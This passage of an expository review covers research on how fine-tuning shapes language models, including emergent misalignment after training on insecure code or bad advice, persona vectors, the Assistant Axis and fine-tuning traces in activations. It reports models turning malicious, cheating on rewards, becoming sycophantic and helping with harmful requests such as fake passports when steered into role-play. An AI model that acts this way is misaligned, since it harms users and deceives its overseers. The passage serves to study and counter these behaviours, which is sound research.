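The effect also depends on how long training continues. In the seven training runs on insecure code that produced it, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before any significant malicious behaviour appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost none after 8 of its roughly 40 training steps and a great deal by the end. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early. Stopping early didn't work for medical advice, where the general change appeared early, while the model was still learning the task.

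Other results make the phenomenon look erratic. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a base model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more likely to choose malicious answers and others slightly less likely, and the direction switched repeatedly over the course of pretraining. Rao and colleagues found that superficial features of the data, such as answer length, strongly affected whether a model appeared to become malicious or to recover. Their affected model also gave harmful answers to harmless questions but did not become much more likely to help with harmful requests, so the change in character was incomplete.

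### Why poems stay poems and bad advice spreads

The contrast between the poetry-trained model and the malicious one is smaller than it first appears, because the two experiments measured different things. Hewitt and colleagues recorded how often a judge preferred the model's answers, but not how often it wrote unwanted verse. They also took only the most probable token at each step, while studies of emergent misalignment usually sample many answers from the model's probabilities. A model that would answer a tax question in verse one time in five could look normal with the first method and very odd with the second. The stray hash signs from the maths-trained model show that the single-task datasets did affect unrelated answers.

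A real difference probably remains, and the mixture argument may explain it. Compare two hypotheses about the writer of the training responses, a general one *G* and a narrow one *N*. For the poems, *G* could be a writer who answers everything in verse and *N* a writer who produces verse when someone asks for it. Both predict the training poems equally well, so training doesn't change the odds between them from what they were after pretraining. Hardly anyone answers tax questions in verse, so *N* remains much more likely. For insecure code, *G* could be someone who wishes people harm and *N* someone who writes flawed code but is otherwise decent. The data again barely distinguish them, but the pretraining data contain many examples of *G*. If the odds of *G* to *N* were one to four, a fifth of unrelated answers would come from the malicious writer. For a prompt consisting of two chess ratings,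 a source that writes only chess games is quite plausible.

Training on insecure code is harmless when the user in the examples asked for it, which the mixture also explains. This finding has led to a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers add text to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which this cut the rate of malicious answers in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent, although suitable prompts could still bring the behaviour out. There is also some evidence about where the malicious character comes from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for pretraining documents that activate the same internal features as the misaligned models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

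But the account predicts the wrong timing. If the training data never favour *G* over *N*, both should gain together as the model learns the task, and malice shouldn't appear only when the model has almost finished learning it. The direction of the effect also shouldn't flip between nearby points in pretraining, when the mix of characters in the text has hardly changed. These results suggest that it also matters how the network stores what it knows and how gradient descent changes it.

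On this second view, training finds the general solution because it is easier to reach. Soligo and others (2026), cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found general misalignment much easier to achieve than a narrow version, by measures of efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how much the loss falls for a given size of change to the network, and stability is how well the solution survives small disturbances.

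A toy model shows how an existing shared feature can lead training toward the general solution. Let a model's tendency to give bad advice in one field be *ma* + *s*, where *a* affects every field, *s* affects only this one, and *m* is the strength that pretraining gave the shared connection. Both *a* and *s* start at zero. Gradient descent changes *a* in proportion to *m* and *s* in proportion to 1, so *ma* grows *m*² times as much as *s*. The fraction of the change that carries over to other fields is therefore *m*²/(*m*² + 1), which is nine tenths if *m* is 3 and one tenth if *m* is 1/3. Bad advice might have a strong shared connection, through a general notion of a harmful speaker, whereas verse might not, because whether a text is in verse depends mostly on what someone asked for.

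A network can learn a narrow skill without harmful side effects, but ordinary training doesn't push it to do so. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. None of the schedules produced a model that learned the task without also becoming malicious, and in general the malicious behaviour increased as the loss on the training data fell. Zhao and colleagues had more success by adding a penalty to the loss, based on KL divergence, for departing from the model's earlier behaviour under a reference prompt. In reinforcement learning, this reduced cheating on the reward from between 42 and 55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent, and the model's accuracy still improved.

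In the early-stopping results, a model that mastered insecure coding without turning malicious evidently learned a narrow solution first. This conflicts with the toy model, in which the narrow and general parts grow together from the start. But the general part may have grown from the start and stayed too weak for a significance test to detect. Training length doesn't explain why the poetry results differed, because Hewitt and colleagues' poetry runs lasted about 45 to 180 steps of 64 examples each, at least as many steps as the insecure-code runs.

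Zhao and colleagues offer a third answer, based on the context in which a model learns a habit. They trained two small chat models on four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), producing 120 trained versions. For each version they measured narrowness, which is the rate of the habit under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. They also measured how far each training prompt moved the model's internal state, before any training, from its state with no system prompt. Prompts that moved it further tended to produce narrower habits, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while one learned under a prompt for a more distant character tended to stay with that character.

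In a further experiment, the researchers first trained the model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt, and then taught it the habits. Sycophancy learned under the playful prompt now spread more, with narrowness falling from 26.0 to 5.6 points. Extra training in general may explain some of this drop, because a comparison run that changed a different prompt, and left the distances almost unchanged, also lowered narrowness to 16.9. But the same run made cheating on rewards narrower, so extra training doesn't always broaden a habit.

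This is good evidence about why a habit spreads from one character to another, but it doesn't explain why the model trained on poetry didn't answer everything in verse. Hewitt and colleagues trained that model under the same plain template they used for testing, so a shared context isn't enough to spread a habit. The request must matter too. Sycophancy, for instance, is a way of treating the user that can appear in response to any request. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, across four pairs of fields, sycophancy learned in one field appeared in the other at nearly the same rate.

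The two kinds of experiment also began with different models. Hewitt and colleagues started with base models, which had no settled assistant character to lose, whereas most work on emergent misalignment starts with finished assistants. Further training might therefore expose malice by weakening the safety training that had suppressed it. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The answers that readers had rated worst made the models more malicious, but the answers rated best did too, to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues' controls, which were trained on correct answers, can't rule out this explanation, because GPT-4o had written those answers itself and training on them would hardly have changed it.

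Loss of safety training can't be the main cause, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Its behavior showed little general malice beforehand, but after training on wrong answers it became about as malicious as the ordinary version's did.

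## Word-by-word comparison of models before and after tuning

Win rates and test scores compare whole answers. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, compares models one token at a time to find where in an answer tuning makes a difference.

### How the base model ranks the tuned model's choices

The researchers first have the tuned model answer a request, always choosing its most probable next token. Then, at each position in the answer, they give the base model the same request and the answer up to that point, and check how highly it ranks the token that the tuned model chose. They used 1,000 requests and three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and its tuned version. Llama 2 Chat had been through both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences, while Vicuna and Mistral Instruct had only been instruction-tuned.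 These are the results for Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat.

| Type of position | Base model's rank for the chosen token | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1st | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2nd or 3rd | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4th or lower | 7.8% |

The last row is approximate. It follows from the paper's combined figure of 92.2 per cent for the first two rows, but the paper also gives a range of 5 to 7 per cent for shifted positions across the three pairs.

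Shifted tokens are mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer. Some open it politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), some start a list ("Here", "1"), and others introduce a caution or a refusal ("However", "sorry", "cannot"). "Rem" is the first piece of "Remember", which often begins a closing reminder. Words that state facts tend not to shift. In one answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the animal's size were also the base model's first choices.

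The method makes the base model look more like the tuned model than it is, because the context at each position is text that the tuned model wrote. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", untuned Llama 2 can complete the answer about the Chihuahua, but it would seldom have written that opening itself. Many tokens are also nearly forced, such as the "ember" after "Rem", so any two competent models will agree on a good share of tokens. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to two much less similar models, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write out long reasoning. Through most of a long answer, the two still made the same choice about 70 per cent of the time. Agreement of 77.7 per cent is therefore weak evidence that tuning changed little.

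Even two models that agree on most tokens will rarely match throughout a passage. If they agreed independently at each position with probability 0.777, they would match on every token of a 20-token passage about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.777²⁰). In a 400-token answer, they would differ at about 89 positions. In ordinary use the texts would diverge further, because each model would continue from its own words.

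### Few changes can still be complicated ones

Hewitt and colleagues object that a change in 22.3 per cent of tokens is not negligible, and that even a sparse change need not be simple. They compare the two models to chess engines. A weak engine might choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

One experiment shows how much can depend on a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, paired a 32-billion-parameter base model with each of two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two versions used training recipes called SimpleRL and DAPO. One model in each pair wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the other supplied the next token wherever their predictions differed by more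 than a set amount.

| Swap | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base model's text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL model's text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base model's text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO model's text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

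Where the two models differed substantially, the trained model's first-choice token was already among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 per cent for SimpleRL. But the team had to run both models side by side to find these positions, so the experiment does not give a simple rule for improving the base model. Chat style may be easier to describe, since the three hand-written rules of Hewitt and colleagues reproduced a small part of it.

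### Three examples in a prompt

If a few words of an assistant's text can make a base model write like an assistant, a prompt containing such text might do the same. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL. Its 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant, then gives three sample requests with answers. The requests concern renewable energy, a detective questioning a suspect, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a numbered list where appropriate, and a short summary. In the answer about the friend, they expressed sympathy, raised the ethical problem and suggested something better to do.

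GPT-4 then scored the helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement of each model's answers to 800 ordinary requests. ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average over all six qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Request in a plain template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
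| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, the two stronger base models scored higher than the versions their developers had tuned. GPT-4 scored only about 4.8, and Llama 2 70B reached 4.62 with just one example.

The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 with a few plainly written examples and no description of an assistant. It scored 3.72 when the researchers searched 800,000 request–response pairs for examples similar to each new request. It scored higher still with the description and three fixed examples in the right style. About a third of the gain over plain examples came from safety, where the score rose from 1.97 to 4.29, presumably because one of the three examples showed how to handle a harmful request.

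Good presentation raises these scores, a weakness they share with LIMA's win rates. Human judges agreed with the automated comparisons 87.8 per cent of the time, so the preference was real, but models with the URIAL prompt remained well behind OpenAI's on coding and mathematics. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for models that act through software. Their result is strong evidence about style, because a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the base model must already have been able to write this way.

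### Fewer ways to continue

A token's rank can stay the same while its probability changes a great deal. For example, a base model might give its first choice a probability of 0.3, and the tuned model might give the same token 0.99. The rank comparison would class that position as unshifted, although the base model would usually write a different token there and the tuned model almost never would.

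Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this kind of change with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If *H* is the entropy of a whole response (its average surprise in bits, when the model writes it) and *N* is its length in tokens, then

branching factor = 2^(*H*/*N*).

A branching factor of 2 means that each token is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. Over ten tokens, that gives 1,024 equally likely continuations, while a branching factor of 1.2 gives about six.

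Tuned models typically had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where tuning in some cases cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. This makes tuned models less sensitive to the settings that control random sampling. When the researchers moved from cautious to unrestricted sampling on a set of science questions, the base model Llama 3 70B's score fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, while its tuned version's score fell only from 78.5 to 75.9 per cent.

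A few words from a tuned model can narrow a base model's choices too. Yang and colleagues had the untuned Llama 3 70B write answers. Whenever the probability of its most likely next token was low, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the large model's branching factor then fell. The small model's words probably added little knowledge and worked mainly by steering the base model towards text it could already write.

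A tuned model's answers to the same prompt are also closer in meaning, which the branching factor doesn't measure. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3 and used a separate network to measure the distance between their meanings. For story prompts, the average distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in a tuned one, even though a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A language model used as a judge still preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

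Some of the variety lost in tuning came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following format rules, but only 38 per cent remained on a set of short programming problems.

### Instruction tuning, preference training and rewards

After instruction tuning, developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning may follow. The developers of Olmo 3 released the model at every stage, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much diversity each stage removed. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

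| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The training data seem to matter as much as the method. The developers trained Think on 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, and nearly all of its loss of diversity came at that stage. They made Instruct by further instruction tuning Think on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some diversity and left more for DPO to remove. RL-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. It kept most of its diversity but was much less reliable than Think on school maths.

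Yang and colleagues found a similar division of effects in story writing. In OLMo 2 7B, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO lowered it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent for instruction tuning. In a third series of models, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and two methods of preference training each lowered it further to 2.17.

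Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured the diversity of OLMo 2 7B's responses in a different way. They gave a separate base model nine responses to a prompt and measured how much these helped it predict a tenth, with a correction so that nonsense wouldn't count as diversity. By this measure too, diversity fell at every stage of post-training.

Instruction tuning therefore usually narrows a model's output more than preference training does, although the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is an exception. A thousand examples might not narrow it as much, because Olmo 3's instruction-tuning sets were about two thousand times larger than LIMA's. The token ranks show no clear extra effect of preference training. Llama 2 Chat had preference training and Vicuna and Mistral Instruct did not, but all three had low shares of shifted positions and similar lists of shifted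 words.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes far fewer predictions than supervised tuning does. In the Qwen team's models, more than 83 per cent of positions were almost unchanged after training with DAPO, and more than 98 per cent with SimpleRL, while supervised tuning of the same base model changed many more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also reports much lower KL divergence from the starting model after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning uses answers the model wrote itself, while supervised training teaches it to imitate text from another source.

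### Whether the difference fades

If tuning only selects a kind of text that the base model can already write, the two models should differ mostly near the start of a response. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in averages over their 1,000 requests. The KL divergence between the models fell over the course of the response, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose, approaching 1 towards the end. Soon after the fifth position, that token's average rank in the base model's predictions was better than fifth. Li and colleagues also found that disagreement between an instruction-tuned model and its base model fell early and then stayed low.

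Part of this fading would happen without selection, because text becomes more predictable as it goes on. When two models are both nearly certain of the next token, they will usually agree on it, regardless of tuning. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually declines along a response in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again.

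The prediction also sets a limit on the total difference, which is harder to test than the trend. For a helpful answerer with a share of one in a million, the base model can find a response at most 20 bits more surprising than the tuned model does, however long the response is. The ranks give a minimum for the base model's surprise. A token it ranks second or third has a probability of at most 1/2 and so costs at least 1 bit, and a token it ranks fourth or lower costs at least 2. With the shares in the first table, a 400-token answer costs the base model at least

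400 × (0.145 × 1 + 0.078 × 2) ≈ 120 bits.

Pure selection would then require the tuned model's own answer to have a surprisal of at least 100 bits under that model, or a quarter of a bit per token. A model with a branching factor of 1.2 averages about that much on text it samples. But Lin and colleagues' answers consist entirely of the tuned model's most likely token at each step, so their surprisal should be lower. This is some evidence against pure selection, but it isn't decisive, because the branching factors come from other models and Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens when they calculated them.

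The loss of diversity is a further reason to expect a lasting difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that helpful answerers in the pretraining text have a branching factor of 2, and that the tuned model writes only some of what they might write, with a branching factor of 1.2. If the possible continuations are equally likely in each case, the divergence is log2(2/1.2), or about 0.74 bits per token. Over 400 tokens that is 295 bits, far more than the 20 bits needed to select the answerer. A small divergence per token at the end of a response is compatible with this, because even a tenth of a bit per token adds up to 20 bits in 200 tokens. Nobody knows how varied the original source was, though, and if helpful answers were already as uniform as the tuned model's, this extra divergence would disappear.

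Supervised training on reasoning tasks has a clearer effect throughout the response. In *Sparse but Critical*, the supervised model differed most from its base model near the start, but the difference stayed elevated across the whole response. With reinforcement learning, the difference was high at the start, low in the middle and slightly higher again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Selection explains the large early difference in chat models well and much of what follows reasonably well, but it is probably not the only change.

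### Reasoning models keep diverging

Models trained to reason at length do not follow the fading pattern. Li and colleagues took responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, and checked whether smaller models from the same family would have chosen the same tokens. Disagreement with a 1.5-billion-parameter base model fell to about 20 per cent early in the response, then rose to about 30 per cent and stayed there. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of that size gave much the same result.

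The persistent gap must come mostly from the reasoning training, not the difference in size, because the predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained on similar data, were much closer to the large model's from the beginning.

Many of the tokens on which the models disagree look stylistic, such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", but a "wait" can make the model check a calculation it would otherwise have skipped. These tokens cluster at the beginnings of sentences, where disagreement was around 40 per cent, and it fell to about 15 per cent within a few tokens. Li and colleagues used this in a method where the large reasoning model writes the first few tokens of a sentence and a small model finishes it. On four sets of maths and science problems, the combination kept 86 to 100 per cent of the large model's performance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation.

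Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is "not as superficial as instruction-following". The token swaps in the Qwen team's solutions support this conclusion, since changing a few dozen plausible words erased the gains from training. The difference between the models also returns with every new sentence, so the total difference eventually exceeds any fixed limit as the response grows. Reasoning training must therefore do more than select a source at the start.

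## Evidence from inside the network

Comparing two models' answers shows where they differ, but not what tuning changed inside the network. The mixture argument implies that a base model already represents something like a helpful answerer, and that tuning makes this representation more active. Researchers have looked for this representation in the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They have found several of the assistant's traits in base models, but also features of tuned models that have no clear counterpart before tuning.

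### Finding a direction and testing it

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen of them. For each token it keeps a list of thousands of numbers, the activations, and each layer adds its own output to this list. If politeness corresponds to a fixed pattern in the list, researchers can find the pattern by averaging. They record the activations while the model writes polite responses and while it writes rude ones, then subtract:

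*v* = (average activations, polite) − (average activations, rude).

The result *v* is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. An activation *h* has the position *h*·*v*/‖*v*‖ along it, which means multiplying the matching numbers, adding the products and dividing by the length of *v*. To test the direction, researchers push the activations along it while the model writes, which they call steering. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the formula

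*h* ← *h* + *c* × *μ* × *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *μ* is the typical length of an activation at that layer and *c* sets the strength of the push. Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it. In this invented example the activations have only three numbers, so *v* is (3, −4, 0), with length 5.

| | Activations | Position along *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Average of polite responses | (4, 1, 5) | 1.6 |
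| Average of rude responses | (1, 5, 5) | −3.4 |
| A new response | (2, 2, 6) | −0.4 |
| The same, after a push of length 2 | (3.2, 0.4, 6) | 1.6 |
| The same, with the direction removed | (2.24, 1.68, 6) | 0 |

The third number never changes because its average was the same in both groups. Averages can mislead. If the polite responses also happened to be longer, *v* would partly track length, so steering is needed to check whether *v* makes the model politer.

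### Persona vectors

Chen and others (2025), a group that included Anthropic researchers, automated this procedure so that, as Lambert explains, it needs only a plain-language description of a trait. They prompt a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, discard unsuitable responses, and subtract the averages to get a "persona vector." Steering with a negative *c* can suppress the trait in a finished model.

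*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and others showed that the same persona vectors can detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning, and that post-training can push a model's character along these directions, often unexpectedly. Movement along a vector therefore indicates which trait has appeared, but that vector may not be the cause. Fine-tuning alters many directions at once, and a direction that only moves along with the one responsible would be just as useful as a warning.

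To find out when such directions form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour from 17 versions of Olmo 3 7B saved during pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably obey an instruction to be malicious, so they described a character called Alex who wants to cause harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet.

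Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. Malice reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The early directions also steered the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity to the final versions started at only about 0.3, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

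Steering didn't always have a large effect. In one test on base-model text, the malice vector raised the average score from 1.6 to about 14 on a 100-point scale. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found broadly similar results in another model, Apertus 8B, except that most malice vectors from earlier in pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

They also steered Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. Steering towards rudeness became less effective after instruction tuning, which fits the polite tone of the training examples used in that stage. Steering towards malice and sycophancy became less effective only after DPO, which trains the model on preferred and rejected answers. These results suggest that post-training adjusts how readily a model expresses traits it already represents, but they don't establish that it does so by pushing along the vectors used for steering.

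### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied how models represent the assistant character as a whole, rather than its separate traits. They used three finished chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. In each role, it answered the same 240 questions under five prompts. The researchers averaged the activations for each role that the model played successfully, then calculated the main directions in which these averages differed.

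In all three models, the most important direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as a bard, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' normal behaviour lay almost at the consultant's end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly as

(average activations as the default assistant) − (average over all fully played roles).

Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more likely to adopt another identity. When a prompt told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. With moderate steering, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant persona made the models less likely to comply when a prompt told them to play a character who would help with harmful requests.

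The axis also affects base models. Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious callings. The models also described themselves more often as having traits such as friendliness and kindness. The researchers infer that the assistant grew mainly out of helpful human characters, and that associations such as being an AI came later.

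This agrees well with the persona selection model. But both base models date from 2024, so their pretraining text could have included chatbot conversations, and the result doesn't show that the axis would exist in a model trained only on human writing. The main directions in the space of roles also accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations across ordinary chat responses. Much of the rest presumably reflects content and grammar.

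A finished model can also move along the axis during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each type of subject. The chat models stayed near the assistant's end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Most of the movement followed the latest message, although "drift" suggests a gradual slide. The content of that message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous response. Practical questions could return the model to the assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen had been playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations,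 it returned to that range, and then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

The further a response lay from the assistant's end, the more often the model tended to give a harmful answer on the next turn. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance wasn't the only factor, since the angel and demon personas lay about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

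Lu and colleagues then prevented the activations from falling below a typical assistant's position *τ* on the axis. With *u* as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule was

*h* ← *h* − *u* × min(*h*·*u* − *τ*, 0).

The method leaves *h* unchanged when its position along the direction is already above *τ*, and otherwise raises that position to *τ*. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The direction therefore helps control the assistant's behaviour as well as describe it.

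### Why one push can alter every answer

A small change can affect style everywhere if it pushes the activations along a direction that the network uses in every context. The arithmetic is simplest at the last step, where the network computes a score for each possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling of the activations, the score is *a*·*h*, where *a* is a fixed list of numbers for that token. If tuning adds the same push *d* to every activation, the score becomes

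*a*·(*h* + *d*) = *a*·*h* + *a*·*d*.

The extra term *a*·*d* doesn't depend on the text. If the term is 2 for "Here" and 0 for "Give", the probability of "Here" relative to "Give" rises by a factor of about 7.4, whether the request is about cooking or tax law. Hewitt and colleagues did much the same by hand when they changed the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts.

A push at an earlier layer can do more, because the later layers combine it with information about the request. A push towards politeness might produce thanks at the start of one answer and an apology in another. A push also takes few numbers to specify. In a network with 8,192 activations per token, it consists of 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth as many as the adapter described at the start, which changes a single grid of weights.

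Training sometimes produces this kind of solution by itself. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the riskier of two options in many scenarios, without telling it which one was risky. The model then described itself as inclined to take risks, although no training example had taught it to describe itself that way.

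In one experiment, an adapter on a single layer added almost the same direction to the network, apart from occasional changes of sign, whether the model read a training example or an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. A model trained with a single vector instead of an adapter described itself correctly at least as often. For a model trained to choose the safe option, the words most closely associated with the direction included "cautious" and terms for "reduce" in several languages.

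Their explanation is that the base model already had a general representation of risk, which other parts of the network used for many purposes. Training on choices activated this representation, and the effect appeared wherever the network used it. A style of answering could spread from a thousand examples in the same way. However, the experiment didn't involve chat tuning, and its adapters were small enough to favour simple solutions.

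Single vectors can also account for much of the effect of reasoning training. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vectors in a base model and obtained a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The vector at the last layer mainly affected the first token of a solution, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports gains on maths benchmarks similar to those of full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. These results are consistent with TinyLoRA's success with 13 numbers. Where the vectors fell short, an adapter usually closed the gap, which shows that adding a constant vector isn't always enough.

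A successful steering test doesn't show which direction a developer's training used, because many directions can produce the same behaviour. In one task, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the name of a real city or mathematical function with a code name, and trained a vector that let the model identify what the code name meant. Using the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the code name also worked, at least in early layers, but the trained vector was usually very different from it. Training runs with different random starting points also produced vectors that had little in common with one another.

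### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

A more direct approach is to subtract a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterwards. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Some of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, others had been trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

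The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages still showed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference translated into tokens such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers steered with the difference from the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

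Using these clues and five questions to the models, an automated investigator based on GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. It managed 39 per cent without the clues, even with fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference helped the models predict their fine-tuning data. In three small models, they took only the part of the activations along this direction and reset it to its value before fine-tuning. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. This is stronger evidence than a steering test because the direction comes from the change that training made, and removing it undoes part of what the model learned.

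The researchers describe the push as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favoring text about cakes. When ordinary text is mixed in, the same habit raises the loss on that text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about a false fact weakened the trace substantially, and with equal numbers the investigator usually failed. This fits the earlier suggestion that training on LIMA builds up the style its examples share.

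However, ordinary chat tuning left no clear trace of this kind. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of three models from the Qwen and Llama families. Apart from a few Chinese phrases at one position, such as "on the basis of", the average difference between the two versions' activations was no more revealing than the activations of a single model. A constant push on all text therefore poorly describes how these models became assistants.

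One likely reason, suggested by Minder and colleagues, is that developers train on varied conversations with little shared subject matter. Another is that the samples contained no chat template, so a change that depends on the template could be large in conversation but nearly invisible in the samples. Nobody has applied the method to a model tuned on a thousand examples like LIMA's, which would be closer to the small amount of late training discussed here.

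A model's behavior can also change when training leaves only a faint trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing unrelated conversations into the bad-advice training data weakened the traces, but the models remained about as malicious. The paper therefore cautions against treating narrowly tuned models as stand-ins for chat models.

### Features that appear only in the chat model

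Some of what chat tuning does may be new, and an average difference would be a poor way to find it. A feature that becomes active only when someone asks about the model's feelings, for example, would almost vanish in an average over web pages. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, searched for such features in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a shared dictionary of features for a base model and its chat version. It describes both models' activations for the same text as sums,

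*h*_base ≈ *f*₁*b*₁ + *f*₂*b*₂ + … and *h*_chat ≈ *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + …,

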